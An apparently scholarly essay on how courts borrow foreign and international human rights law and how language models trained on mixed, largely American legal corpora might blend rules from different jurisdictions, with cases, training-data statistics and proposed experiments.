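The Constitutional Court showed how to use that choice in *S v Makwanyane* (1995), under a similar clause in the interim constitution. Before abolishing the death penalty for murder, the judges surveyed American, Indian, Canadian and European decisions on it, and weighed them rather than simply counting countries. Justice Chaskalson pointed out that the US Constitution mentions capital crimes, while South Africa's did not mention the death penalty, so American decisions upholding it carried less weight.

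In Israel, permission to borrow from foreign law comes mostly from judges. The Basic Law on human dignity and liberty, passed in 1992, lets a statute restrict a right only for a proper purpose and "to an extent no greater than is required". It doesn't mention foreign law. In *United Mizrahi Bank v. Migdal* (1995), the Israeli Supreme Court interpreted these words using a proportionality test that drew on Canadian and German decisions. It applied such a test in *Beit Sourik* (2004), about the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. The judges accepted that the army's route served security, but cancelled much of the disputed section because a less protective route would have done far less harm to Palestinian farmers. Proportionality is now Israeli law, and a model can state it without mentioning Canada or Germany. The borrowed test has limits, though, since the same court refused to balance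 anything against the ban on torture in its 1999 interrogation judgment.

| Governing law | Outside source | Who gave permission | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Convention rights | Strasbourg decisions | Parliament, section 2 | Court must take them into account but need not follow them |
| South Africa, Bill of Rights | International law | Constitution, section 39 | Court must consider it |
| South Africa, Bill of Rights | Foreign law | Constitution, section 39 | Court may consider it |
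| South Africa, legislation | International law | Constitution, section 233 | Court must prefer a consistent reading if it is reasonable |
| Israel, constitutional rights | Foreign cases on proportionality | Supreme Court | Persuasive, though the test itself now binds |
| US, Eighth Amendment | Foreign and international practice | Supreme Court, over dissent | May confirm a result but does not control it |

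All of these permissions belong to courts. A South African judge who reads German cases and adopts a new rule can change South African law, but a language model that reads the same cases can produce, at best, a good argument. The model does nothing wrong by presenting it as an argument that a South African court could accept. If it presents the result as the current rule, however, it has blended the two systems, even though a judge could properly have taken every step.

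### Foreign law in *Roper v. Simmons*

The American permission is the most disputed. Christopher Simmons was sentenced to death for a murder he committed in Missouri at 17. Missouri's highest court set aside the sentence in 2003, and the US Supreme Court affirmed in 2005 by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relied first on the number of states that had rejected the death penalty for juveniles and on the Court's own judgment that juveniles are less culpable than adults.

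Kennedy then noted that the United States was the only country that still officially allowed the penalty. Every other country except Somalia had ratified a UN convention on children's rights that forbids it. Britain, whose 1689 Declaration of Rights was the model for the Eighth Amendment, had abolished the penalty decades earlier. Kennedy wrote that world opinion was "not controlling our outcome" but provided "respected and significant confirmation".

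The holding would stand without this part of the opinion, so answers about the case can be graded quite precisely. "The Court found support in international opinion" is correct. "The Eighth Amendment forbids executing juveniles because the UN convention does" is a blend, because it treats confirmation as a binding reason. The same reasoning would also forbid life imprisonment without the possibility of release for offenders under 18. As Justice Scalia pointed out in dissent, the convention prohibits that sentence too, and the majority had treated it as an available alternative.

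Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Thomas, opposed importing any foreign law. He argued that the Senate's refusal to accept a treaty ban on executing juveniles was evidence against an American consensus rather than for one. He also accused the majority of citing foreign law selectively. Most countries did not share America's rule excluding illegally obtained evidence or its strict separation of church and state, yet the Court had not reconsidered either. He called it "sophistry" to cite foreign law when it agrees with one's own view and ignore it otherwise.

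Scalia's less famous point about mandatory sentences is more relevant to language models. He suspected that many countries that do not execute juveniles also have mandatory death sentences for some crimes, which the US Constitution forbids. In such a country, a fixed age limit may be the only thing that protects a 17-year-old from execution, whereas an American jury can already consider the defendant's youth. A rule taken from one legal system may therefore have a different effect in another, because its effect depends on the rules around it.

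Justice O'Connor also dissented, but the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Justice O'Connor the Internationalist* (2005) notes that she rejected Scalia's position on foreign law. She dissented because she saw no American consensus and did not think an international one could make up for that. *The Supreme Court and foreign sources of law* (Calabresi, 2005) quotes her view that the American understanding of human dignity is not "wholly isolated" from values elsewhere. Six justices therefore accepted foreign law as relevant, although only five voted for the result. The Court cited foreign practice again in *Graham v. Florida* in 2010. The present majority would probably give foreign practice less weight, but the Court has not overruled either case.

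### Talfiq

Islamic jurists were arguing about composite rules centuries ago. Sunni law has four main schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, which disagree on many points but generally accept each other as legitimate. *Talfiq*, roughly "piecing together", means combining rulings from different schools in a single act or transaction. It differs from *takhayyur*, which means choosing one school's ruling on a question instead of another's.

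Marriage provides a standard example. In the Hanafi school, an adult woman can marry without a guardian, but the contract needs two witnesses. The Maliki school requires a guardian but does not make witnesses a condition of the contract itself, as long as there are witnesses before the couple live together. Suppose a couple take the Hanafi rule on guardians and the Maliki rule on witnesses, and marry with neither:

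| School | No guardian | No witnesses at the contract | Is the marriage valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | Acceptable | Not acceptable | No |
| Maliki | Not acceptable | Acceptable | No |
| Composite | Acceptable | Acceptable | Yes |

Each school would accept one of the two omissions but reject the marriage. Many classical jurists prohibited *talfiq* for this reason. The same objection applies to blended answers from a model, because every component may come from a real legal system even though no court would accept the whole. A fact-checker who verified each component separately would miss the problem.

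Other jurists allowed *talfiq*, at least when the person was not just collecting the most convenient rules, and modern legislators have used it extensively. Egypt's 1946 law on wills requires a bequest to grandchildren whose parent died before the grandparent. The drafters took the idea of a compulsory bequest to relatives who do not inherit from Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century jurist in Spain who belonged to none of the four schools. They then specified the beneficiaries and limited the bequest to one third of the estate, a combination that no classical school had taught. Egyptian courts apply the rule because the state enacted it. A composite rule becomes law when someone with authority over the governing law adopts it, which is also what distinguishes authorised borrowing from blending.

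The analogy is imperfect. A defender of *talfiq* can reply that all the schools interpret one divine law, so a believer who combines their rulings still follows that law. Texas and Belgium do not claim to interpret the same law, and a defendant in Texas cannot choose the Belgian statute on hate speech.

### The argument that rights law is converging

A more ambitious defence of merged rules is that legal systems are converging anyway. Stone Sweet and Mathews, in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (2008), trace the spread of proportionality from Germany to Canada, South Africa, Israel, the European courts and international trade law. They conclude that almost every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted its main elements by the end of the 1990s, with the partial exception of the United States. Möller, in *The Global Model of Constitutional Rights* (2012),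 argues that this development is also morally justified. In his account, rights protect personal autonomy even in trivial matters, and proportionality is the test for which restrictions the state can justify.

Neither work is about language models. To make them into a defence of merged rules, one would need four premises:

1. Courts in most constitutional systems now use the same test for restrictions on rights.
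2. Courts that use the same test reach much the same results.
3. Where a country's law still differs, the common standard is at least as good.
4. A model that merges many countries' rules will end up with the common standard.

If all four were true, a merged answer would usually be harmless, and sometimes better than the local rule.

The claim about a common test is the strongest of them, but it has large exceptions. American judges still use tiers of scrutiny for much of constitutional law, definitions such as the one in *Brandenburg* for unprotected speech, and historical tradition for gun laws. Proportionality applies only to qualified rights, so courts never use it to decide whether torture was justified. Courts that share the test don't always apply it the same way. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, observed in 2007 that Canadian judges tend to decide cases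 by asking whether the state had a less restrictive option, while German judges more often reach the final step of weighing benefit against harm.

Two rulings on a French law are good evidence against the claim about results. Since 2011 France has banned people from covering their faces in public, which in practice affects Muslim women who wear a full veil. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted the ban as a proportionate way to protect the conditions of "living together", and gave France a wide margin of appreciation. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which supervises a treaty with a very similar guarantee of religious freedom, considered two women's complaints about the same law. It found that France had not shown the ban to be necessary and proportionate. The two bodies applied the same general form of test to the same statute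 and reached opposite results. A model that had learned only "restrictions must be proportionate" could not answer a question about either decision.

Scholars disagree about whether the common standard is better, which is a moral question. In a later article, *All Things in Proportion?* (2011), Stone Sweet and Mathews argued that American courts would do better with proportionality than with tiers of scrutiny. Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), objected that balancing treats rights as quantities to trade off and hides the moral reasoning that judges ought to give openly. Even if Stone Sweet and Mathews are right, their argument is a reason for American judges to change the law, and a lawyer who advises a client as if the law had already changed may lose the case.

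The premise about what a merger produces seems to me the weakest of the four, if "seems" is even needed.

Courts converge because judges read each other's reasons, keep what fits and reject the rest, as Chaskalson did with the American cases. Combining fragments of text involves no such selection. The earlier example that joined *Brandenburg*'s category of incitement to the definition in *Féret* removed the American safeguards without adding the European requirement that the penalty be proportionate. The result was not proportionality or any other standard that courts share.

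The convergence argument holds in a narrower range of cases. If a model used Strasbourg's phrase "pressing social need" in an answer about a Canadian restriction on speech, the error would often make no difference, because Canadian judges also ask whether the aim is important enough and the means proportionate. A grader could reasonably treat borrowed vocabulary as a minor fault when the two systems share a test.

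### Two meanings of "the right rule"

A merged standard is appealing partly because "the right rule" is ambiguous. It can mean the rule in local law (the descriptive sense) or the rule an AI system ought to follow when it acts there (the normative sense). Someone can know exactly what a country's blasphemy law prohibits and still think that no AI system should help enforce it.

For the descriptive question, Kuzma argues that a system should rebuild the legal argument in each jurisdiction's own terms, or report that none exists, rather than carry a conclusion from one country to another just because the texts look similar. If a user asks which federal constitutional provision gives an adult murderer in Michigan the review that *Vinter* requires in Europe, a model should answer that there isn't one.

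Some experiments on human rights test what models endorse rather than what they say the law is. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to help write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They translated the scenarios into eight languages and scored eleven models' answers from 1 (strong rejection of the restriction) to 5 (strong endorsement). The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil rights. They also accepted more restrictions during natural disasters than during civil unrest or in normal times.

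These scores measure what models endorse. The scenarios refer only to "the government", so no country's law governs them and no answer can be legally correct or incorrect. In the steering experiment, the scores shifted substantially when the researchers instructed models to act as staunch defenders of government authority or of individual rights, whereas an accurate report of German law should be the same under either instruction.

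The study's average score also combines different kinds of rights, since the 24 articles it tested include freedom of expression and the ban on torture. An emergency can affect whether a restriction on expression is lawful, but it can never justify torture. A model that became more permissive in emergencies might therefore be right about expression and badly wrong about torture.

### When national and international law give different answers

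The descriptive question can itself have two correct answers. Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, and victims accused his government of large-scale torture. After his overthrow he lived in Senegal. Victims brought a case there in 2000, but the Senegalese courts held that the country's procedural code gave them no jurisdiction over crimes a foreigner had committed against foreigners abroad. Senegal had joined the UN Convention against Torture in 1986 but did not pass the necessary legislation until 2007.

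Belgium, which wanted to try Habré itself, sued Senegal. In *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)* (2012), the International Court of Justice found that Senegal had breached the Convention by failing to investigate promptly and to submit the case for prosecution. The judges rejected Senegal's excuses, including lack of money and its own courts' rulings. Here they relied on Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), under which a state "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. The judges treated this rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Vienna Convention.

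Article 27 leaves national law in force. A lawyer in Dakar who asked in 2001 whether the local courts could try Habré needed the answer "no", and a model that answered "yes, because the Convention requires it" would have misled her. If she had asked whether Senegal was complying with the Convention, the answer would also have been "no". A merged answer, such as "Senegal had no duty to prosecute because its courts lacked jurisdiction", uses the national rule to override the international one, which Article 27 prohibits.

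The International Court of Justice held that the torture ban is peremptory because it rests on widespread practice, appears in many international instruments, and is part of the domestic law of almost all states. But the court did not extend that status to every rule connected with torture. Senegal's treaty duty to prosecute covered only acts after 26 June 1987, when the Convention entered into force for it, although Senegal was free to prosecute earlier ones. A model would therefore be wrong to infer from the ban's peremptory status that Senegal had to prosecute all acts of torture since 1982.

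### What an AI system should do

Suppose a country has joined the UN Convention but later passes an emergency statute that lets police beat suspects to prevent an attack, and its courts enforce the statute. Two people consult the same AI system. One is a lawyer whose client the police have beaten, and the other is a police commander who wants a written procedure for the beatings.

The best argument for fidelity to local law is that a lawyer needs to know that the national courts will probably dismiss her claim, so that she can look for another remedy before a deadline passes. A system that instead described the law as it ought to be would leave her client worse off. Legislators and judges also have a better claim to decide the law than a foreign software company, because they answer to the country's public, however imperfectly, and the company does not. If its system quietly replaced national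 rules with ones the company preferred, the people affected might never find out. Scalia's complaint about "like-minded foreigners" would apply more strongly to a company than to judges.

The commander's request shows the weakness of this position. A system that followed local law would help any government that legalised an abuse before committing it. An international minimum avoids this, and for torture it is unusually easy to defend against the charge of imposing foreign values. Nearly every country's law bans torture, and this country accepted the ban by treaty, so the system would be holding the government to its own commitment. Article 27 prevents the state from citing its own statute as a defence.

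The minimum is much harder to identify for other rights. The two international bodies that examined the French ban on face coverings disagreed about it. Treaty obligations also vary from state to state. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, states can modify their obligations by reservation unless the reservation defeats the treaty's purpose. The United States did this for ill-treatment short of torture. A developer who programmed in a detailed "international standard" for speech or religion would be choosing among several standards.

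Stating both rules, each with its source, serves the lawyer best. She learns that the statute blocks her claim in domestic courts even though the state is in breach of international law, and that she may be able to complain to the UN Committee if the country accepts such complaints. The commander also needs both rules, because an answer that covered only the emergency statute would leave out his risk of arrest when he travels. In *Furundžija* (1998), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that other states need not recognise a national law authorising torture and could prosecute a torturer who had relied on it. The main drawback of stating both rules is that a careless answer may present them as competing opinions, so that the user picks whichever one suits him.

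But after stating both, the system must still decide whether to write the commander's procedure. The strongest reason to refuse is the peremptory ban, and the system can refuse without misdescribing the statute. The case for following local law is much stronger when a French official asks for help drafting a notice about the face-covering ban, because no peremptory norm forbids the notice and the court whose judgments bind France has accepted the law. The system could still mention that the UN Human Rights Committee disagreed.

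## How training on mixed legal texts could merge rules

A language model could learn merged rules from training text that mixes many countries' law without marking which country each passage comes from. The companies behind the largest commercial models do not publish lists of their training texts, but academic researchers have published several collections of legal text that give some idea of the mixture. The best documented collections date from 2022 and 2023 and are small by current standards. Researchers used them mainly to train models that fill in missing words or classify documents, not chatbots.

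### What the collections contain

*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) collects about 256 gigabytes of English text from 35 sources. It contains 10.2 billion words of American court opinions from the database CourtListener and about 20 million words of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, a ratio of roughly 500 to 1. (The paper's text mentions only 42 decisions from the European court, but its table lists about 8,000 documents, which fits the word count better.) The imbalance comes partly from licensing. The researchers left out the main free database of British and Irish judgments because it forbids storing copies.

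Much of the American text does not state the law as a court would. Another 7.2 billion words come from court filings, which include the arguments of parties who lost. The collection also has legal advice from Reddit, filtered by users' votes, and memoranda from the US Department of Justice's Office of Legal Counsel, which wrote the 2002 advice on torture and necessity. Henderson and colleagues warn that the memoranda are not ground truth for the law.

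Chalkidis, Garneau and colleagues (2023) tried to cover more countries in *LeXFiles and LegalLAMA*. Their LeXFiles collection has 18.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the legal systems of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, India, the European Union and the Council of Europe, but about 94% of the tokens are American. It has 11.4 billion tokens of US case law, 145 times the 78.5 million from the Council of Europe's court in Strasbourg.

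The largest of the three is *MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023), with 689 gigabytes of text in 24 languages from 17 jurisdictions. About half of it is American text in English, because it includes the whole Pile of Law. Brazilian court decisions make up 12.6 billion words, more than all the other national sources that the researchers collected themselves. A country's share of a collection depends on how freely its courts publish, which has little to do with how often users ask about its law.

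| Collection | Size | Languages | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law | 256 GB | English | About 99%, by Niklaus and colleagues' count |
| LeXFiles | 18.8 billion tokens | English | About 94% |
| MultiLegalPile | 689 GB | 24 | About half |

Decisions of UN treaty bodies hardly appear. LeXFiles has no section for them, and the UN material in the Pile of Law consists of speeches to the General Assembly. The UN Committee against Torture has also written little. Even a generous guess of 1,000 decisions of 6,000 words each would total 6 million words, less than a thousandth of the word count of the CourtListener opinions in the Pile of Law.

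Less is known about the legal text in current models' training data. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data of recent, publicly documented models at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues found that about one document in a thousand in mC4, a large web crawl, contained legal text. If that proportion held for the newer models, each would have been trained on 14 to 36 billion tokens of legal text from the web alone, roughly one to two times the size of LeXFiles. This is only a rough estimate, because the proportion counts documents rather than words and developers can add court databases to their web data.

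The open collections of 2025 suggest that such additions would again be largely American. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) draws on CourtListener, US government publications and the Caselaw Access Project, a scan of American court decisions. The scan contains 6.7 million cases from 360 years, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes a collection of US federal and state law, British law and EU law that is at least ten times the size of either the Pile of Law or MultiLegalPile. The legal part of Common Corpus comes mostly from the EU and the United States. It has 22.6 billion tokens from CourtListener and 1.8 billion from the UN's digital library. Treaty-body decisions are probably a small part of the UN material, since the library also holds resolutions, reports and meeting records.

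Developers can repeat small sources and thin out large ones, so how much a model reads from each legal system can differ from that system's share of the raw text. Chalkidis and colleagues resampled their sources this way when they trained their LexLM models. Their published figures match taking the square root of each source's share and rescaling. This cut the ratio of US to Strasbourg case law from 145:1 to about 12:1, and the US share of all the text from 94% to about 70%. *LexSumm and LexT5* (2024), which used the same collection for another model, gives the US share as roughly 70%, probably because of this resampling.

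### Labels beside the text

All three collections record where their texts came from, but not in a way that would necessarily teach a model which country each rule belongs to. LeXFiles is split into named parts, such as "us-court-cases" on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data. That name does not distinguish California cases from Michigan or federal ones. It is also stored outside the text of the judgments, so a model is trained on it only if the developers add it to the text.

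MultiLegalPile lists a jurisdiction for most sources but groups its totals by language. The German-language decisions come from Germany and Switzerland, and the French ones from Belgium, France, Luxembourg and Switzerland. A model could therefore encounter Swiss and German rules in the same language and similar vocabulary. MultiLegalPile lists no jurisdiction for its 106 gigabytes of legal text from the web. Niklaus and colleagues found these pages by searching for patterns such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8", which show that a page cites a law but don't identify the jurisdiction. An "Art. 3" on such a page could belong to any of several treaties or constitutions.

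Common Corpus labels each item with its licence, language, subject collection and other details. A developer can use these labels to select French legal documents, for example, but selecting Belgian ones would take further work.

Most judgments identify their court on the first page. But models process long documents in pieces, and almost all the models that Niklaus and colleagues trained could process only 512 tokens at a time, less than two pages. A piece from the middle of a judgment might discuss whether a penalty was proportionate without naming a court or a country. Current models process much longer pieces, so fewer pieces of judgments lack this information. Blogs, forum posts and student notes may still lack it entirely, because their writers often assume readers know the jurisdiction.

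### An idealised model of the choice

A simple formula makes it easier to see what has to go wrong for rules to merge. Let *x* be everything the model has in front of it, meaning the user's question and the answer so far, and let *j* be a jurisdiction. Then

> p(rule | x) = Σⱼ p(j | x) · p(rule | x, j)

The probability of stating a given rule is a sum over jurisdictions. Each jurisdiction's term is the probability that it is the relevant one, given the text so far, times the probability of stating the rule if it is.

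Suppose a user asks when the government may punish someone for a leaflet and names no country. The model starts with probabilities, invented for this example, of 0.70 for US law, 0.25 for the European Convention and 0.05 for a UN treaty. If it has learned each system's rule perfectly, 70% of its answers will give the American rule, 25% the European one and 5% the UN one. Some of these will be wrong-jurisdiction answers, but none will be blended, because the formula averages probabilities, not the rules themselves.

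The same formula applies to each new phrase, and each phrase changes the probabilities for the next. Suppose the answer uses the word "proportionate", which lawyers in all three systems use, though not equally often:

| | US | European Convention | UN treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the word | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Chance of "proportionate" in this system | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Product of the two | 0.0140 | 0.0125 | 0.0015 |
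| Probability after the word | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The last row divides each product by their sum, 0.028. One shared word has almost eliminated the American lead. The phrase "margin of appreciation" would have a much larger effect. If its probabilities in the three systems are 0.0001, 0.02 and 0.001, it would raise the European share from its first-row value to about 0.98.

An answer can therefore start out more likely to describe American law, reach a word that both systems use, and finish by describing European law. This is harmless if nothing before the shared word was specifically American, because the whole answer then describes European law. The answer blends the two systems only if it includes something specific to one before switching to the other.

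Suppose it opens with "strict scrutiny", a phrase with a probability of 0.01 in American text and 0.00001 in the other two. The probability that the text is American rises above 0.999, and "proportionate" barely changes it. The chance that the next phrase is "margin of appreciation" is then about 1 in 8,500. If the model fails to use the opening words, the chance is about 1 in 110, nearly eighty times higher.

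Shared vocabulary makes it possible for a model to merge rules from different jurisdictions, but a model that followed the formula exactly would rarely do so. A model that often merges them either gives too little weight to the words that identify the jurisdiction, which is an error in p(j | x), or has learned that jurisdiction's rule wrongly, which is an error in p(rule | x, j). Training on mixed text could cause both errors.

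### Frequent rules displacing rare ones

Research on "knowledge overshadowing" describes a fault of the first kind. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) defines it using two sets of statements in the training text, one common and one rare. All the statements share some words, but each set also has its own distinguishing words and correct ending. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt contains the shared words and the rare set's distinguishing words, but the model in effect ignores the distinguishing words and outputs the common set's ending.

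As a legal example, suppose two prompts both ask, "A politician's leaflets insult immigrants. Can the state convict him?" and differ only in whether they add "in Ohio" or "in Belgium". If the training text discusses American free speech cases hundreds of times as often as Belgian ones, the model may apply *Brandenburg* to the Belgian politician.

The paper calls such an output an amalgam of the two statements, but in legal terms it is a wrong-jurisdiction answer, because it states the whole American rule. Overshadowing would produce a blend only if it affected part of a rule. For example, a model asked about an overcrowded prison in Italy might correctly state that Article 3 requires a minimum level of severity, then add that officials must have known of the risk, because American text often puts that condition next to the words "prison conditions". This is a plausible extension of the paper's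 findings, which concern general facts.

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) tracks overshadowing during training and reports that the popularity of the dominant knowledge, the size of the model and the amount of training data affect when it begins and when the model recovers. Overshadowing in a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one. Recovery coincided with changes in certain attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a remedy that needs no retraining. It scores how strongly the common condition in a prompt suppresses the rare one, predicts an error if the score passes a threshold, and then reduces the common condition's influence on each word of the answer. A lawyer could do a rough version of the first step by deleting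 "in Belgium" from the question. If the answer stays the same, the words probably had no effect.

Some evidence from law suggests that the legal system with more training text does not always have more influence on a model. Chalkidis and colleagues tested how well models could restore words hidden in legal documents. Their large LexLM model restored 83.3% of the hidden words in Strasbourg judgments and 74.8% in American ones. A general-purpose model of the same size, without special legal training, restored 75.7% and 72.5%. Legal training therefore improved the Strasbourg score by 7.6 percentage points and the American score by only 2.3, even though the training data included about twelve times as much American case law as Strasbourg case law. *LexSumm and LexT5* similarly reports that, of eight tests of legal vocabulary, its model improved least on two American ones, naming criminal charges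 and naming the sections of a contract.

I would interpret these scores cautiously. Strasbourg judgments repeat set phrases, which makes their words easier to guess, and many of the hidden words were ones like "of". The test also gives the model a passage from a real judgment, so the surrounding words identify the legal system, whereas a user's question about Belgium may contain only one word that does. But the results show that a model can learn the language of a system that makes up 0.4% of its legal text if its developers repeat that text often enough.

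### One concept for several laws

The second fault, a wrongly learned rule, could arise because models reuse what they learn. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the processing used the same internal features, which are patterns of activity that stand for a concept, in all three languages. Language-specific parts of the network then supplied the word. This sharing is efficient for "small" and "large" but riskier for "proportionate", which means different things at the European Court of Human Rights and in American sentencing law. If one feature represents both meanings, training on thousands of European judgments could change what the model outputs about sentencing in Michigan.

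The Anthropic study did not examine legal concepts, so the last step is an inference. Direct evidence from law shows only that training on cases from one legal system can help a model with another. In *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis (2022) trained models to predict whether the Swiss Federal Supreme Court would approve or dismiss a case. Models trained on cases in German, French and Italian together predicted better than models trained on each language alone. Adding translated cases from India, whose law is very different, improved the predictions further.

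This result is encouraging for predicting Swiss outcomes but less reassuring about rules, because a model can predict "dismissed" without stating any rule, Swiss or Indian. The model may have learned from the Indian cases what a weak argument tends to look like. Henderson and colleagues hoped for this kind of benefit when they argued that training on diverse legal sources should teach general skills. But a model that reuses legal skills across borders could also reuse legal rules.

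Niklaus and colleagues' later results are more mixed. They trained one modest-sized model on all 24 languages in MultiLegalPile and 24 models on one language each. Both approaches averaged 53.5 out of 100 across the languages on a set of classification tasks. In Dutch, though, the single-language model scored 54.3 and the multilingual one 41.6. Mixing languages may have lowered the Dutch score, but the models also differed in vocabulary and length of training. The training data was also divided by language rather than jurisdiction, and much of the Dutch-language material was Belgian legislation.

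### Raters from a few countries

The raters whose preferences developers use in the second stage of training may not know the law in question. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper describes its raters in unusual detail. The company hired about 40 contractors. Of the 19 who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, ahead of Americans. The contractors worked almost entirely in English and followed instructions written by an American company. It is hard to predict from these details which country's law the training favoured, if any. It may simply have favoured answers that read smoothly.

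*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites earlier work by Ryan, Held and Yang, which found that this stage of training can narrow the range of countries a model represents well but did not test legal rules. The practice has also changed since 2022. Developers now hire specialists for some subjects and use models to rate answers against written principles. Anthropic drew some of its 2023 principles for Claude from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such principles could shift a model's account of national law towards an international standard, but it is equally possible that they affect only what the model recommends.

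### Telling the causes apart

These explanations make different predictions, so experiments could in principle separate them:

| Cause | Effect of naming the governing law | Where the foreign element comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about which jurisdiction applies | Error mostly disappears | Any system that the wording makes likely |
| Overshadowing | Error persists if the named system is rare in the training text | The more common system |
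| A concept shared between systems | Error persists even for well-documented systems | Either system |
| Raters' preferences | Uncertain, but the error should be weaker before preference training | Whatever sounded best to raters |

Overshadowing poorly explains the American answer that combined a compelling interest with the margin of appreciation. American text on free speech is far more common than Strasbourg text, so the American rule should displace the European one, not the reverse. A shared concept of judicial restraint would explain the answer better, as would a rater who liked the phrase "margin of appreciation". Overshadowing does explain the opposite error well, where an answer requires Belgium to prove imminent lawless action.

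Uncertainty about the jurisdiction can also have causes unrelated to legal text. For example, Wang and Suresh found that the language of a question affects which country's rules a model assumes. Several causes may also operate together: a model could be unsure which law applies, default to the more common legal system, and then state that system's rule with a borrowed element it learned during training.

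### Labelling the training text

If models merge rules because their training documents aren't marked by source, the obvious remedy is to mark them. In metadata conditioning, researchers put a short description of the source in front of each training document, so that the model learns to predict the text given its source. The label supplies *j* in the formula, so the model no longer has to infer it while learning the rule.

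*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tests a simple form of labelling that uses the web address. A document from Wikipedia, for example, begins with "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads labelled documents for the first 90% of training and unlabelled ones for the last 10%. The final stage matters because models trained only on labelled text did worse on prompts without a label, and most users' questions have none. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched ordinary training while using a third less data. The tests covered general knowledge and reasoning, and the method was designed to make training more efficient rather than to keep legal systems apart.

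Commercial developers have adopted the idea. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes starting each training document with a line that gives its content type, language, subject and source. At first the model was also trained to predict this line. Later the developers kept the line but trained the model to predict only the document that followed. The listed fields do not include jurisdiction, although "source" might reveal it when a document comes from a court's own website.

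A web address often indicates which legal system a text is about. Text from the Strasbourg court's database is almost certainly about the European Convention, and text from CourtListener about American law. But an American law school's site hosts the English translation of the Israeli Supreme Court's 1999 judgment on interrogation, so a label based on the address would mark it as American. A single label also fails for a document that discusses several systems, as *Roper v. Simmons* and *S v Makwanyane* do. Developers would need to label passages in such documents separately, and someone would have to decide whether the South African judges' account of American law in *Makwanyane* counts as American or South African.

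*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a negative result that matters for legal questions. The researchers generated text from artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols, so they knew which grammar had produced each string and could check whether a model had inferred it. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the grammar from a short prompt. With a longer prompt, they caught up and then did better on the task itself.

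The researchers attribute this to practice: a model that always receives the label gets less practice at inferring it. If the same held for law, a model trained with jurisdiction labels would do worse on questions like "Can the police keep me overnight?", which give almost no clue about the country. It would do better on a long account that mentions a Belgian prosecutor and a Belgian statute. A developer could reduce the harm by having the assistant ask for the country whenever a question is short. But strings of symbols are very different from court judgments. An artificial grammar has exact boundaries, while legal systems borrow from each other and share words, so the size of the effect in law is unknown.

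### An experiment with invented countries

Two parts of this explanation rest on evidence from law. The published collections of legal texts are largely American and label their sources unevenly, and the Swiss experiment shows that training on several countries' cases changes a model's behavior. The steps linking the training data to that change are inferred from studies of overshadowing, shared concepts and source labels, which used general facts, ordinary words and artificial strings. None of these studies measured whether a model stated a legal rule that no court applies.

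To test this directly, researchers could train the same model several times on the same legal texts, changing only the mixture. The ratio of American to Strasbourg cases would be 145 to 1, 12 to 1 or 1 to 1, and each mixture would be used with and without labels. The researchers would then ask every version about the Belgian leaflets and grade the rule in its answer. More blending at 145 to 1 would point to overshadowing. If blending were more common with equal amounts of text, because the model had learned both systems well enough to confuse them, shared concepts would be the better explanation.

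The 78.5 million tokens of Strasbourg case law are too little text to teach a model English. Researchers therefore normally start from a model that can already process English, as Chalkidis and colleagues did, but that model has been trained on an unknown amount of mixed law from the web. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning on *CROSSLEX* has the same limitation.

Researchers could test for merging by writing statutes and judgments for two fictional countries. One country would let officials restrict speech for any proportionate reason, and the other only when violence is imminent. The researchers could then control how often each country appears, how much vocabulary the two share and whether each document names its country. Any rule that combined the two would have to come from this training, because the model could not have read about either country before. But the fictional countries would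 have no textbooks, blogs or arguments from losing parties, which may be where much of the confusion in real legal text starts.

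## Which country's law models assume when none is named

Someone who has lost her job may ask a chatbot what unemployment insurance covers without mentioning where she lives. The model can then infer which country's law applies only from her wording and language. Wang and Suresh tested what models assume in this situation. Their audit covers public law generally, from income tax to food inspection, and includes several human rights topics.

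### How the audit worked

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts and removed country names, statutes, agencies and local terms. The prompts include "Legal protections for freedom of expression", "Legal framework for emergency powers" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". A bilingual researcher prepared each one in English and Mandarin Chinese.

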